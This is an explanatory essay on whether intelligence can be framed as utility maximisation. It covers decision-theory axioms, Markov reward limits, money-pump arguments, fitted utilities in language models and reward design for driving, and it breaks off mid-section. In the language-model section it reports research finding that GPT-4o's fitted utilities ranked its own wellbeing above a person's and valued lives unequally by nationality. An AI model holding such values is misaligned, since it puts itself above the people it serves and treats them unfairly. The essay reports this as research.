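# Specifying utility functions for real-world tasks whose environment and objective are not well defined

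## What does it mean to treat intelligence as utility maximisation?

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, defines a rational agent as one that takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, trace the idea from Aristotle's ethics and Mill's utilitarianism to its formal statement by Frank Ramsey in 1931 and by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947. Early researchers in artificial intelligence used a simpler, logical version, in which an agent takes any action that it believes is certain to achieve one of its goals.

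Under either version, someone has to supply the goal. This is easy for chess, because the rules fix what can happen and who has won. Driving a car, staying alive and being useful to people have no agreed score, and nobody can list in advance everything that might happen. AI researchers have long asked whether the definition still means anything for such tasks, and whether anyone can write the utility function down. These are now practical questions for people who build general systems.

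### The parts of the definition, in chess

A program that plays chess is an agent, a system that receives observations and selects actions. Its environment is everything outside it that determines what it observes after each action, which here means the board, the rules and the opponent. The history is the sequence of actions and observations up to a given moment. In chess, the written record of the moves can serve as the history. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after each history. A complete policy for chess would contain a reply to every legal sequence of moves, most of which nobody will ever play.

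Now score a finished game 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The program cannot be sure of the opponent's replies, so a policy π leads to many possible games h, each with some probability. Its expected utility is

EU(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) × U(h)

Suppose the program has two candidate moves late in a game. One always leads to a draw, and the other leads to a win 60% of the time and a loss 40% of the time. If a win is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, the safe move has an expected utility of 1 × ½ = 0.5 and the risky move has 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. A maximiser of expected utility therefore takes the risk, and that choice is right even in the games it goes on to lose.

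Rescaling the numbers doesn't change which move is better, but changing their relative spacing can. With +1, 0 and −1 for a win, a draw and a loss, the safe move is worth 0 and the risky one 0.2, so the risky move is still better. A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament might score a draw and a win alike at 1, and then the safe move is worth 1 and the risky one still 0.6. With a win at 1 and a loss at 0, the risky move is better exactly when the chance of winning exceeds the utility of a draw. The rules determine who won, but not how much a draw is worth, which depends on the event and the player.

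In many AI systems, a reward function scores each step, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of these rewards, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play using a simple reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the reward for Go as 0 until the final step, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The sum is therefore the result of the game.

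*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, a 2000 paper by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, shows why it matters that the agent maximises the sum of its credits. Hutter imagines a long series of chess games in which the agent receives a credit of 1 at the end of each game it wins. An agent that maximises all its future credits tries to win as many games as it can, as fast as it can. An agent that looks only to its next credit plays very badly, even if the designer refines the credit by counting the pieces on the board. A draw earns nothing under this scheme, a detail Hutter does not dwell on, so within a single game his agent would give up a certain draw for a 10% chance of a win. His one-line rule therefore defines a slightly different game from the one that scores a draw at ½.

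Chess engines also assign numbers to unfinished positions, but these are estimates, not the utility itself. An engine might score White as ahead by a pawn and a half, and it needs such estimates because it cannot search to the end of the game. Russell and Subramanian remark that a program could compute the rational move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The engine therefore maximises its estimate instead of the utility.

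The difference matters because the two numbers go wrong in different ways. If an engine rates a position as a 90% win and then loses half its games from there, the evaluation was wrong, and more computation or practice can correct it. But no number of games could refute the decision to score a draw at ½. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that good predictors converge on the same predictions because there is one reality to check them against. Steering, the page's word for bringing about chosen outcomes, has a free parameter, which is the destination. The chess engine Stockfish steers towards checkmating its opponent, but an equally strong program could steer towards being checkmated. Making a system more capable therefore improves its evaluations but does not correct mistakes in its utility function.

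### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

A chess programmer starts with known rules, a closed set of possible positions and a result that both players accept. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon lists six characteristics of such well-structured problems, and treats a problem as ill structured to the extent that it lacks them. His standard example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house, provided the architect does not use a stock plan.

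| What a well-structured problem has | Chess | Designing a house |
|---|---|---|
| A definite test of a solution that a machine can apply | Yes for a finished game; for a single move only in principle | None at the outset |
| A space containing the start, the goal and every state between | All legal positions | It would have to include every structure and material the architect might consider, ice among them |
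| A representation of the possible moves | The rules of movement | No closed list of steps |
| Room in that space for anything the solver may learn | Doubtful, since a player may reason by analogy from outside the game | No; new considerations keep breaking in |
| Where the solver acts on the world, an exact model of the effects | Exact for the pieces, inexact for the opponent's replies | No; roofs leak and foundations settle |
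| All of this with a practicable amount of computation | Not for a whole game | No; some relevant facts surface late and almost by accident |

Simon considers chess less well structured than its reputation suggests. He calls it well structured "in the small", while a player considers one move, but ill structured over a whole game, because each reply from the opponent changes the problem. A test for the best move exists in principle, but in practice a chess program uses an approximate evaluation instead. He says it is only a slight exaggeration to claim that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised for a problem solver.

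Simon also describes how the formalising happens. The architect begins with little more than a budget and a family size, then recalls a list of things to settle, each with its own requirements. Thinking about the heating brings to mind an indoor temperature of 70°F, the coldest weather to expect and the heat loss through the walls. For an hour or so the architect has a well-structured problem, until another part of the house comes up. Since a machine with a large memory and a means of retrieval could work the same way, he concludes that AI needs no new kind of process for ill-structured problems.

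Half a century later, Roitblat (2025) uses the same distinction to argue against predictions of general AI. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* argues that AI has succeeded only on well-structured problems. Chess and Go are also formal games, in which the physical pieces do not matter, and games of perfect information, in which nothing is hidden or left to chance. People turn messier problems into well-structured ones before giving them to a machine. They choose the training data, the network's architecture, the training task, the measure of progress and the prompt, and the machine adjusts parameters. Roitblat contrasts this with climate change, where much of the work is deciding whether the problem is to emit less carbon, to capture more of it, or to build flood barriers for Venice. Roitblat considers achieving general intelligence an ill-structured problem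 too, with no fixed set of moves towards it and no measure of the distance left.

Simon had already answered a version of this complaint. Some critics held that the real problem solving happens while someone structures the problem. He and Allen Newell replied that, if so, only the first puzzle in a series would give a person any trouble, and the rest would be trivial. Simon still granted that much of the effort goes into structuring. Roitblat's inventory is a fair account of how developers build a model. It is weaker evidence about what the model can later do with a vague request, because a list of what went into training doesn't show how much structuring the trained model does for itself. The more useful lesson for utility functions comes from Simon's architect, who finds tests for his work along the way, from the client, from memory and from handbooks, and never has a complete function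 that scores houses.

### Two unknowns

At the start of his paper, Hutter claims that "most, if not all known facets of intelligence" amount to pursuing a goal or, more exactly, maximising some utility function. His examples include creativity, pattern recognition, language and survival. He writes that the goal of animals and humans is to survive and spread, and that the goal of AI systems should be to be useful to humans. The difficulty for AI as a whole, he acknowledges, is that except in special cases "we know neither the utility function, nor the environment" in advance.

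Not knowing the environment and not knowing the objective are separate kinds of ignorance. A chess program that starts without the rules can learn them, because every illegal move and every reply gives it information about them. A program that knows the rules but not whether to deliver checkmate or avoid it can't learn which by watching games, unless its observations include a score. Hutter's proposal deals with the unknown environment by using a universal prior, a probability distribution over all computable environments that gives simpler ones more weight. The score comes from outside as credit, ultimately from people.

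### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Intelligence is utility maximisation" can be a descriptive claim that, whatever an agent does, an observer can find a utility function that its behaviour maximises. It can be an explanatory claim that agents have their abilities because those abilities help to maximise something. Or it can be a design claim that an engineer can write down the function a machine ought to maximise. All three are plausible at once for a program like AlphaZero, which is probably why people so often make them together.

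The descriptive claim is very easy to satisfy, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a program that resigns every game on its first move is a perfect maximiser if utility is 1 for each history in which it does so and 0 for every other history. The claim therefore rules out no behaviour and predicts nothing beyond the behaviour used to construct the function. Silver and colleagues acknowledge in passing that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour. They also distinguish their own hypothesis from the reward hypothesis, the conjecture that rewards can represent all goals.

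"Reward is enough" tries to explain why intelligence includes abilities such as perception, language and social skill. Its hypothesis is that they all serve one goal, which is to maximise the reward an agent gets from its environment. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find good nuts, planning to decide where to store them, memory to recover them and some social cunning to mislead thieves, and no one has to set a separate goal for each ability. The paper's best evidence is AlphaZero. Earlier Go researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames and had great trouble combining them, whereas AlphaZero learned them together by maximising wins. This is good evidence about Go, which the paper itself calls a simple environment, but extending the hypothesis to the natural world is conjecture, and the paper offers no guarantee about how fast an agent would learn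 there.

Roitblat had replied at once, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), that the thesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless". Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, who work on agents with several objectives, gave the longest answer in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They accept reward maximisation as a model but deny that the reward can be a single number. Silver and colleagues had said that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and part of their reply is that weighted sums miss some reasonable compromises. Suppose a chess tutor should both play strongly and teach, and three programs score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on those two counts. With weights w and 1 − w, the specialists score w and 1 − w, so at least one of them scores 0.5 or more. The balanced program always scores 0.4, so no weighting selects it, although a pupil who wants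 some of both in every lesson would choose it.

The rest of their case is biological. Even if evolution optimises only reproductive fitness, the organisms it produces do not have that goal themselves. They have hunger, thirst, pain and social attachment, which work on different timescales. The rate at which the brain trades one against another shifts with circumstances, so food is worth more to a hungry animal.

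These objections are stronger against weighted sums of rewards than against utility functions. A single number, the lower of the tutor's two scores, can represent the pupil's preference. A function of the whole history can likewise make food worth more after a day without any. Vamplew and colleagues do name one kind of preference that no such function can represent, lexicographic ordering, in which no amount of a lesser good makes up for the slightest loss of a greater one. But the more freely a theorist may adjust the utility function to fit an animal's behaviour, the closer the explanation comes to the trick with the resigning program. The explanatory claim has content only if the reward stays simple and someone fixes it before looking at the behaviour, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero.

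Vamplew and colleagues say that even if utility maximisation could explain intelligent behaviour, it would not show anyone how to design an intelligent machine. Saying that a squirrel maximises "survival" does not help an engineer construct a signal that would make a machine behave like a squirrel. Stuart Russell expects the usual AI practice of giving a machine a fixed objective to become steadily less tenable in real applications, because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. For goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind, Silver and colleagues suggest that people supply the reward as they go, through ratings, questionnaires or plain speech. That may work, but it replaces a written function with a stream of human judgements, which the agent then maximises even when they are faulty.

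*Reward is enough*, by Silver and colleagues, argues that the choice of reward hardly matters for the emergence of intelligence. Its example is an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do really well, the agent might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying tools and found a corporation. If this is right, the pebble collector would look just as intelligent as a machine with a worthwhile goal. That makes the design problem look worse, because an agent's ability is then no evidence that its designer picked the right reward.

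## Does every goal correspond to a utility function?

Most people couldn't put a number on what they want, but they can often say which of two things they would rather have. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such comparisons amount to a utility function. Their theorem is about an agent that compares lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. If the agent's comparisons satisfy four axioms, and only then, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

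### The four axioms

*Completeness* means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference satisfies the axiom, as when someone is equally happy to drink tea or coffee. But a person choosing between a job abroad and a job near an ailing parent may violate it, by neither preferring one job nor being indifferent between them.

*Transitivity* means that preferences don't form cycles. A commuter with transitive preferences who prefers the train to the bus, and the bus to the car, also prefers the train to the car.

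*Independence* means that adding the same chance of a third option to each of two options doesn't change which is better. A diner who prefers the Italian restaurant to the Thai one should still book the Italian if there is a 30% chance of having to cancel and eat at home, whichever they book. In symbols, for any options A, B and C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C.

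*Continuity* means that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. Suppose a commuter prefers a lift from a friend to the bus, and the bus to walking home in the rain. Waiting for the friend risks the walk. If continuity holds, there is some probability of the friend turning up at which waiting is exactly as good as taking the bus. Someone who refused every risk of death, however small, for any convenience would violate the axiom, but anyone who crosses a road to buy a newspaper accepts such a risk.

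The break-even probabilities determine the utilities. On a scale where the lift has a utility of 1 and the walk 0, the bus has a utility of 0.7 if the commuter is indifferent between taking it and waiting for a friend who is 70% likely to come. If a taxi firm offers a 50% chance of an immediate car, which is as good as the lift, and the commuter can still catch the bus otherwise, the offer has a utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. The commuter should therefore prefer it to waiting for a friend who is 80% likely to come, which has a utility of 0.8. Independence lets us substitute 0.7 for the bus in the larger lottery. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, but the commuter's preferences determine the rest.

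Independence is the axiom people most famously break. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. Both options in the first pair include an 89% chance of £1 million, and both in the second include an 89% chance of nothing. The choice over the remaining 11% is the same in each pair, so no utility function fits both preferences. Goals with a fixed limit on risk can also break independence.

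### From a utility function to a reward

A utility function can score a whole history at once, whereas most learning systems receive a reward at each step. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards), proposed that step-by-step rewards are always enough. His reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which goals it holds for. They define a goal as a preference over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. The definition leaves out the environment because the environment determines only which histories can happen.

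If a goal satisfies the four axioms, it has a utility function u over histories, and a reward follows at once. Write h·t for the history h followed by the step t, and let the reward for that step be the change in utility it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

If the empty history has a utility of 0, the rewards over three steps are u(h₁) − 0, u(h₂) − u(h₁) and u(h₃) − u(h₂). Whatever the goal is, these sum to u(h₃), the utility of the whole history, because the other terms cancel. But the agent, or whoever hands out the reward, has to remember everything that has happened so far, and Bowling and colleagues point out that a bounded agent may not be able to compute such a reward.

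Practical systems mostly use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. This needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery A with the step t put in front of it. Each step t has a discount γ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B, the agent is indifferent between

(t·A) with probability 1/(1+γ), otherwise B

and

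(t·B) with probability 1/(1+γ), otherwise A.

Writing out the expected utilities and rearranging gives a simpler statement:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Adding the same first step to two futures may shrink the difference in their value, but it can't change which is better. Suppose a traveller values a week in Rome at 10 and a week in Skegness at 4, and both start with a day's delay at the airport. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the difference falls from 6 to 5.4, and Rome is still better. With γ = 1, if the two holidays are equally likely, the traveller doesn't care which one has the delay.

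The theorem now takes only a line or two. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own. The equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The value of a history is therefore the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. Applying the rule repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, the discounted sum that reinforcement learning maximises. The discount may differ from step to step. A discount of 1 at every step makes the sum a plain total of the rewards, and a discount of 0 marks the end of an episode. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that every goal expressed by a Markov reward satisfies all five axioms.

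Their answer to Sutton is therefore conditional. They don't count the irrational choices that psychologists have recorded as evidence against him, because a person's goal is distinct from their behaviour in pursuing it. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how anyone would find out what the goal is if the behaviour doesn't show it.

### Delivering exactly one parcel

Suppose a robot's goal is to deliver exactly one parcel, and delivering none is as bad as delivering two or more. This goal satisfies the first four axioms, because it can be represented by a utility of 1 for every history with exactly one delivery and 0 for every other. It can therefore be expressed as a reward that depends on the whole history, which is +1 for the first delivery, −1 for the second and 0 for any after that.

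No Markov reward will do. Let d be the step of delivering a parcel. One delivery has to beat none, so r(d) must be above 0. Two deliveries are then worth

u(d·d) = r(d) + γ(d)r(d) = r(d)(1 + γ(d))

which is also above 0, so two deliveries can't rank with none. With r(d) = 10 and γ = 0.9, one delivery scores 10 and two score 19, and a robot that maximises this reward will go on delivering parcels for as long as it has any.

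Neither a negative discount nor a reward for waiting would fix the reward. A discount of −1 would make two deliveries worth 0, but the theory doesn't allow negative discounts, and three deliveries would be worth 10 again. A reward for waiting fails because delivering must rank above waiting before the first delivery and below it afterward. If the two steps look the same on both occasions, a Markov reward must rank them the same way both times. The goal breaks the fifth axiom because putting a delivery in front of two futures reverses their order.

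Putting a delivery counter in the observation fixes this. The reward can then depend only on the latest step, with 1 for a delivery when the counter is at 0, −1 when it is at 1 and 0 when it is at 2 or more. With a discount of 1, one delivery scores 1, two score 1 − 1 = 0 and three score 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. These are the same rewards as before, but the robot no longer needs the whole history, because the counter records the one fact about the past that matters. Bowling and colleagues describe a general form of this repair, in which the designer, who may observe more than the agent does, can base the reward on a state that includes a small machine for tracking what has happened.

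So the goal determines what the observation has to contain. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) builds a theory of the mind on this idea. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route as the same, but someone who also wants a coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass the café. The parcel and coffee examples need very little extra information. A robot that had to keep its promises would need a list of them, and one that had to treat customers fairly over many years would need a record of each one. In the extreme case, the observation contains the entire history, and requiring the reward to depend only on the latest step no longer restricts anything.

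### Other goals without a Markov reward

Other tasks have the same problem as the parcel. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to state a task, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. For each, it gives examples that no Markov reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The four policies that each keep to one direction should be equally good, and better than all others. But if left and up are both optimal moves from every square, a policy that goes left on some squares and up on others is also optimal.

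They also sampled tasks at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found some that no Markov reward could express in nearly every setting they tried. They give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that there is none. The algorithm needs a description of the environment, which is a problem for a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will be in, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

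A counter or a note of the last direction would fix these examples, but some goals need a different fix. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. More memory alone wouldn't help, because the expected utility of a random mixture is an average of the utilities of its parts, so it can't be higher than the best of them. The same difficulty arises for a parent with one ticket and two children who would rather toss a coin than give the ticket to either child. This preference breaks the independence axiom if the outcomes are just "Anna goes" and "Ben goes", but not if they include how the child was chosen, such as "Anna goes after a fair toss" and "Anna goes because I chose her".

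Each of these repairs is reasonable by itself, but they all add to the description of the outcome. The more an outcome may include, the easier the axioms are to satisfy, and the less we learn from an agent satisfying them.

### Can others exploit an agent that breaks the axioms?

The theorem gives no reason why an agent should satisfy the axioms. The usual argument is the money pump. Suppose a tenant prefers flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £10 for each move to a flat she prefers. Starting in A, she pays to move to C, then to B, then back to A. She has lost £30, and her preferences would lead her to repeat the cycle. This is a good argument for transitivity, at least for an agent that doesn't foresee the sequence of trades.

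Completeness is harder to defend. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Take a graduate who can't compare a job in Leeds with a job in Oslo. Adding a £1,000 bonus to the Leeds offer doesn't settle the matter, which shows that she isn't indifferent, because £1,000 would tip the balance for anyone who was. The pump works like this:

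1. She holds the Leeds offer with the bonus.
2. A recruiter proposes to swap it for Oslo. She doesn't prefer what she has, so she may accept, and she does.
3. The recruiter proposes to swap Oslo for Leeds without the bonus. Again she has no preference against the swap, and she accepts.

She now has the Leeds job without the bonus, which she likes less than the offer she started with. Her preferences allowed each swap but, unlike the tenant's, never required one.

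According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the most extensive defence of the axioms is by Gustafsson (2022), who argues for completeness with a money pump and then uses completeness to derive transitivity, independence and continuity. The defence of all four axioms therefore depends on whether that money pump works.

In his 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the theorems cited in this debate prove that an agent which satisfies certain axioms acts like a maximiser of expected utility, but not that every other agent will throw away something it values. An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The graduate may swap Leeds with the bonus for Oslo. She then refuses Leeds without the bonus, because it is worse than the Leeds offer she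 gave up, so the recruiter gets nothing even though she still can't compare Oslo with Leeds. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that Petersen (2023) turned this defence into a formal choice rule that makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable to money pumps.

Defenders of completeness can reply that the policy makes the graduate's choices depend on the past. Someone who had never held the bonus offer could reasonably swap Oslo for Leeds, but the policy rules out that swap for the graduate, even though she faces the same choice. If a rational choice depends only on what lies ahead, her refusal is irrational. But that premise is no more obvious than completeness itself, and the parcel robot also has to take account of what it has already done. A better reply is that the policy gradually fills the gaps in her preferences. After refusing, she acts as if she ranked Oslo above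 Leeds without the bonus, and after enough offers an observer might not be able to tell her from someone with complete preferences. Even so, the ranking the observer sees would depend on the order in which the offers arrived, so it would not be the goal she began with.

Incomplete preferences cause another problem when outcomes are uncertain. A common way to represent them is with a set of utility functions, where the agent prefers one option to another if every function gives it a higher expected value. For example, a shopper who can't compare apples with oranges might have one function that counts apples and another that counts oranges. She can take one of each, or toss a coin for three apples or three oranges. The toss gives her an average of 1.5 apples and 1.5 oranges, so both functions favour it. Yet she prefers neither possible result to one of each, because either way she would lose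 one kind of fruit. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, the independence axiom is incompatible with a principle that rules out choices like the shopper's.

Both sides therefore have to defend their axioms. Money-pump arguments are strong against circular preferences but much weaker against incomplete ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also cites Bales (2023), who argues that behaving as a maximiser of expected utility can have serious drawbacks and only limited benefits. An agent with little time to think may do better by choosing an option that is good enough, even if it sometimes loses a little to a clever trader.

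### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose that the money-pump arguments did succeed, and that every capable agent had to look like a maximiser of expected utility. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows how little would follow, because the trick with the resigning chess program works for any policy at all. For each history h and action a, let

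U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over 100 steps the policy scores 100, and an agent that ever departs from it scores less. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A. Nobody can run a money pump on the twitching robot, because it twitches regardless of what it is offered.

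The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is compatible with any behavior when the outcomes are whole histories of the world. Shah explains that most of its axioms concern probabilities. An observer who knows the whole policy, and sees it produce one history for certain, has no lotteries to check against those axioms. The observer can infer only that the history that happened ranks above the others, and such a ranking is always consistent. The theorem constrains behavior more if the outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, but snapshots leave out much that people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise.

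A utility function over whole histories is informative only if it is much simpler than the behaviour it describes and predicts choices it was not fitted to. Similarly, Shah argues that a utility function explicitly built into an agent has to be fairly simple, and he expects such an agent to pursue goals most of the time.

Requiring choices to follow a single ranking can be demanding. A shopper who chooses between every pair of ten products makes 45 choices, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns of answers. Only 3.6 million of these follow a single ranking of the products, about one pattern in ten million. Finding that the shopper's answers follow a ranking is therefore informative, and it lets an observer who has seen some of the choices predict many of the others. Researchers can use the same test to check whether an AI system has something like a utility function.

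### Fitting utilities to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran this test on large language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, some trivial ("You receive a kayak") and some weighty, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike. The model saw two outcomes, labelled A and B, and had to answer with the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. The researchers asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones.

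A model doesn't always give the same answer, so they fitted a utility with some random variation in it. In this method, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is ahead of y by 1 on average and each has a variance of ½, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of the pairs and checked the predictions on others.

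Utility functions predicted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes produced cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), compared with 25% for random answers. A ranking of sure outcomes needs only completeness and transitivity, so the researchers also asked about lotteries. As models grew, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected under the independence axiom. The researchers then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

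Some of the fitted values were alarming. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and the model's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, and they propose rewriting those systems. In a trial, they trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%.

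The format of the question weakens one part of the case. When a model had no clear favourite, it often gave the same letter regardless of the options' order. GPT-4o tended to answer A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow it, and they found that averaging over the two orders made the utilities fit much better. But a model that couldn't compare the options at all might answer the same way. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises the same problem with the human judgements that developers use to train AI systems. Raters must always pick one answer and can't call two incomparable, so the data look complete even if the raters' preferences aren't. Researchers could test for this in a model by adding $10 to one of two options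 it treats as equal, like the bonus in the Leeds example. If the model was indifferent, it should now prefer the option with the extra money, whereas if its answers stay evenly split, its preferences are incomplete.

A model's answers can also depend on how the questions are worded. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), which replicates a different experiment on moral dilemmas, cites earlier findings that formatting alone can shift a model's answers by up to 76 percentage points and that reordering the options can shift results by 13 to 75%. The original experiment had suggested that reasoning models were more utilitarian than GPT-4o. When the replication removed the confusing features of the prompt, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99 to 100% of the time, as did the reasoning models. Mazeika and colleagues checked for effects of wording by repeating their questions in seven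 languages, with typing errors, with other labels and phrasings, and in the middle of long software logs. The utilities correlated strongly across all the versions, but they ran these checks on only two models, GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. Answers on particular pairs could also change with the wording even when utilities correlate strongly over hundreds of outcomes, so I would trust the overall ranking more than any single exchange rate between lives.

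Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting on seven newer models, with separate rankings for religions, animal species, countries and policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and subject, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and at least 88.9% in each one. They then tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranked highly. They gave the model a competition task, such as writing an essay or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models, which didn't know what the sponsor had promised, picked the better piece of work.

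The promise made no detectable difference. Over 8,400 pairs, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6%. The models had room to improve, because work done after a plain appeal to make a serious effort won 76.8% of its comparisons. What the sponsor would fund did seem to matter when the cause was harmful, since the models' work then beat work with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. This result is harder to interpret, because Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and a trained aversion needn't reflect a general ranking of outcomes.

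A utility function fitted to one kind of question can therefore predict new answers to that kind of question very accurately but fail to predict effort. It may predict other behavior better. In a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Ackerman, models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The seven models also included no flagship from OpenAI or Anthropic. Since Mazeika and colleagues found that choices became more coherent as models grew, the largest systems of 2026 might behave differently.

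## Can good driving be written as a utility function?

The axioms guarantee that any goal satisfying them has a utility function, but someone still has to write it down. Driving is a good test case because most adults know roughly what good driving is and researchers have published many reward functions for it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) examines some of these functions and why good ones are so hard to design.

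### Why the function is hard to write

Good driving is hard to write as a utility function partly because it depends on many things. Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to turn each into a number and then combine the numbers into one.

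Even progress is hard to measure well. Suppose each trip is scored by the share of the route covered, from 0 at the start to 1 at the destination. A taxi service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway would average ½, and so would one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and his co-authors would rather use the one that cancels, as most people would. The value of a drop-off point depends on what the passenger can do there. It also depends on the errand, because someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses much more from a failed trip than someone going for a snack, and the car usually can't detect the difference.

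A designer could score how well a car obeys the law by using the legal penalty for each offence, but these penalties include fines, hours in court and perhaps time in prison, which have no obvious common unit. Passengers' experience is even vaguer. Late braking can frighten a passenger even when the car is in no danger, and a count of collisions won't measure that. A survey might, but people report their feelings unreliably, and few want to fill in a form after every ride.

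Another difficulty is deciding whose interests count. Passengers, taxi firms, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and people who live beside the road all have a stake, and the weight each deserves may differ between regions and vehicles. Designers may therefore need many reward functions, or one that takes local circumstances as an input.

Two designers could easily answer these questions differently, and there is no accepted way to choose between their answers. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure which of two utility functions better serves the people affected. Designers usually train a car on a candidate function, watch it drive and change the function if they dislike the result. All eight research teams that described their process worked this way. The danger is that the function then suits only the learning algorithm and amount of training they used, and nobody knows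 how a car with a different algorithm or more training would drive under it.

The last difficulty is that designers are tempted to reward methods instead of outcomes. Much of a trip's value comes when the car arrives, and a learner rewarded only then has trouble working out which earlier actions helped. Designers therefore add rewards along the way for things that good drivers usually do, a practice called reward shaping.

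### Rewarding the method

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including all they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They devised eight checks for faults such as leaving out something people care about, counting the same thing twice or contradicting an obvious preference.

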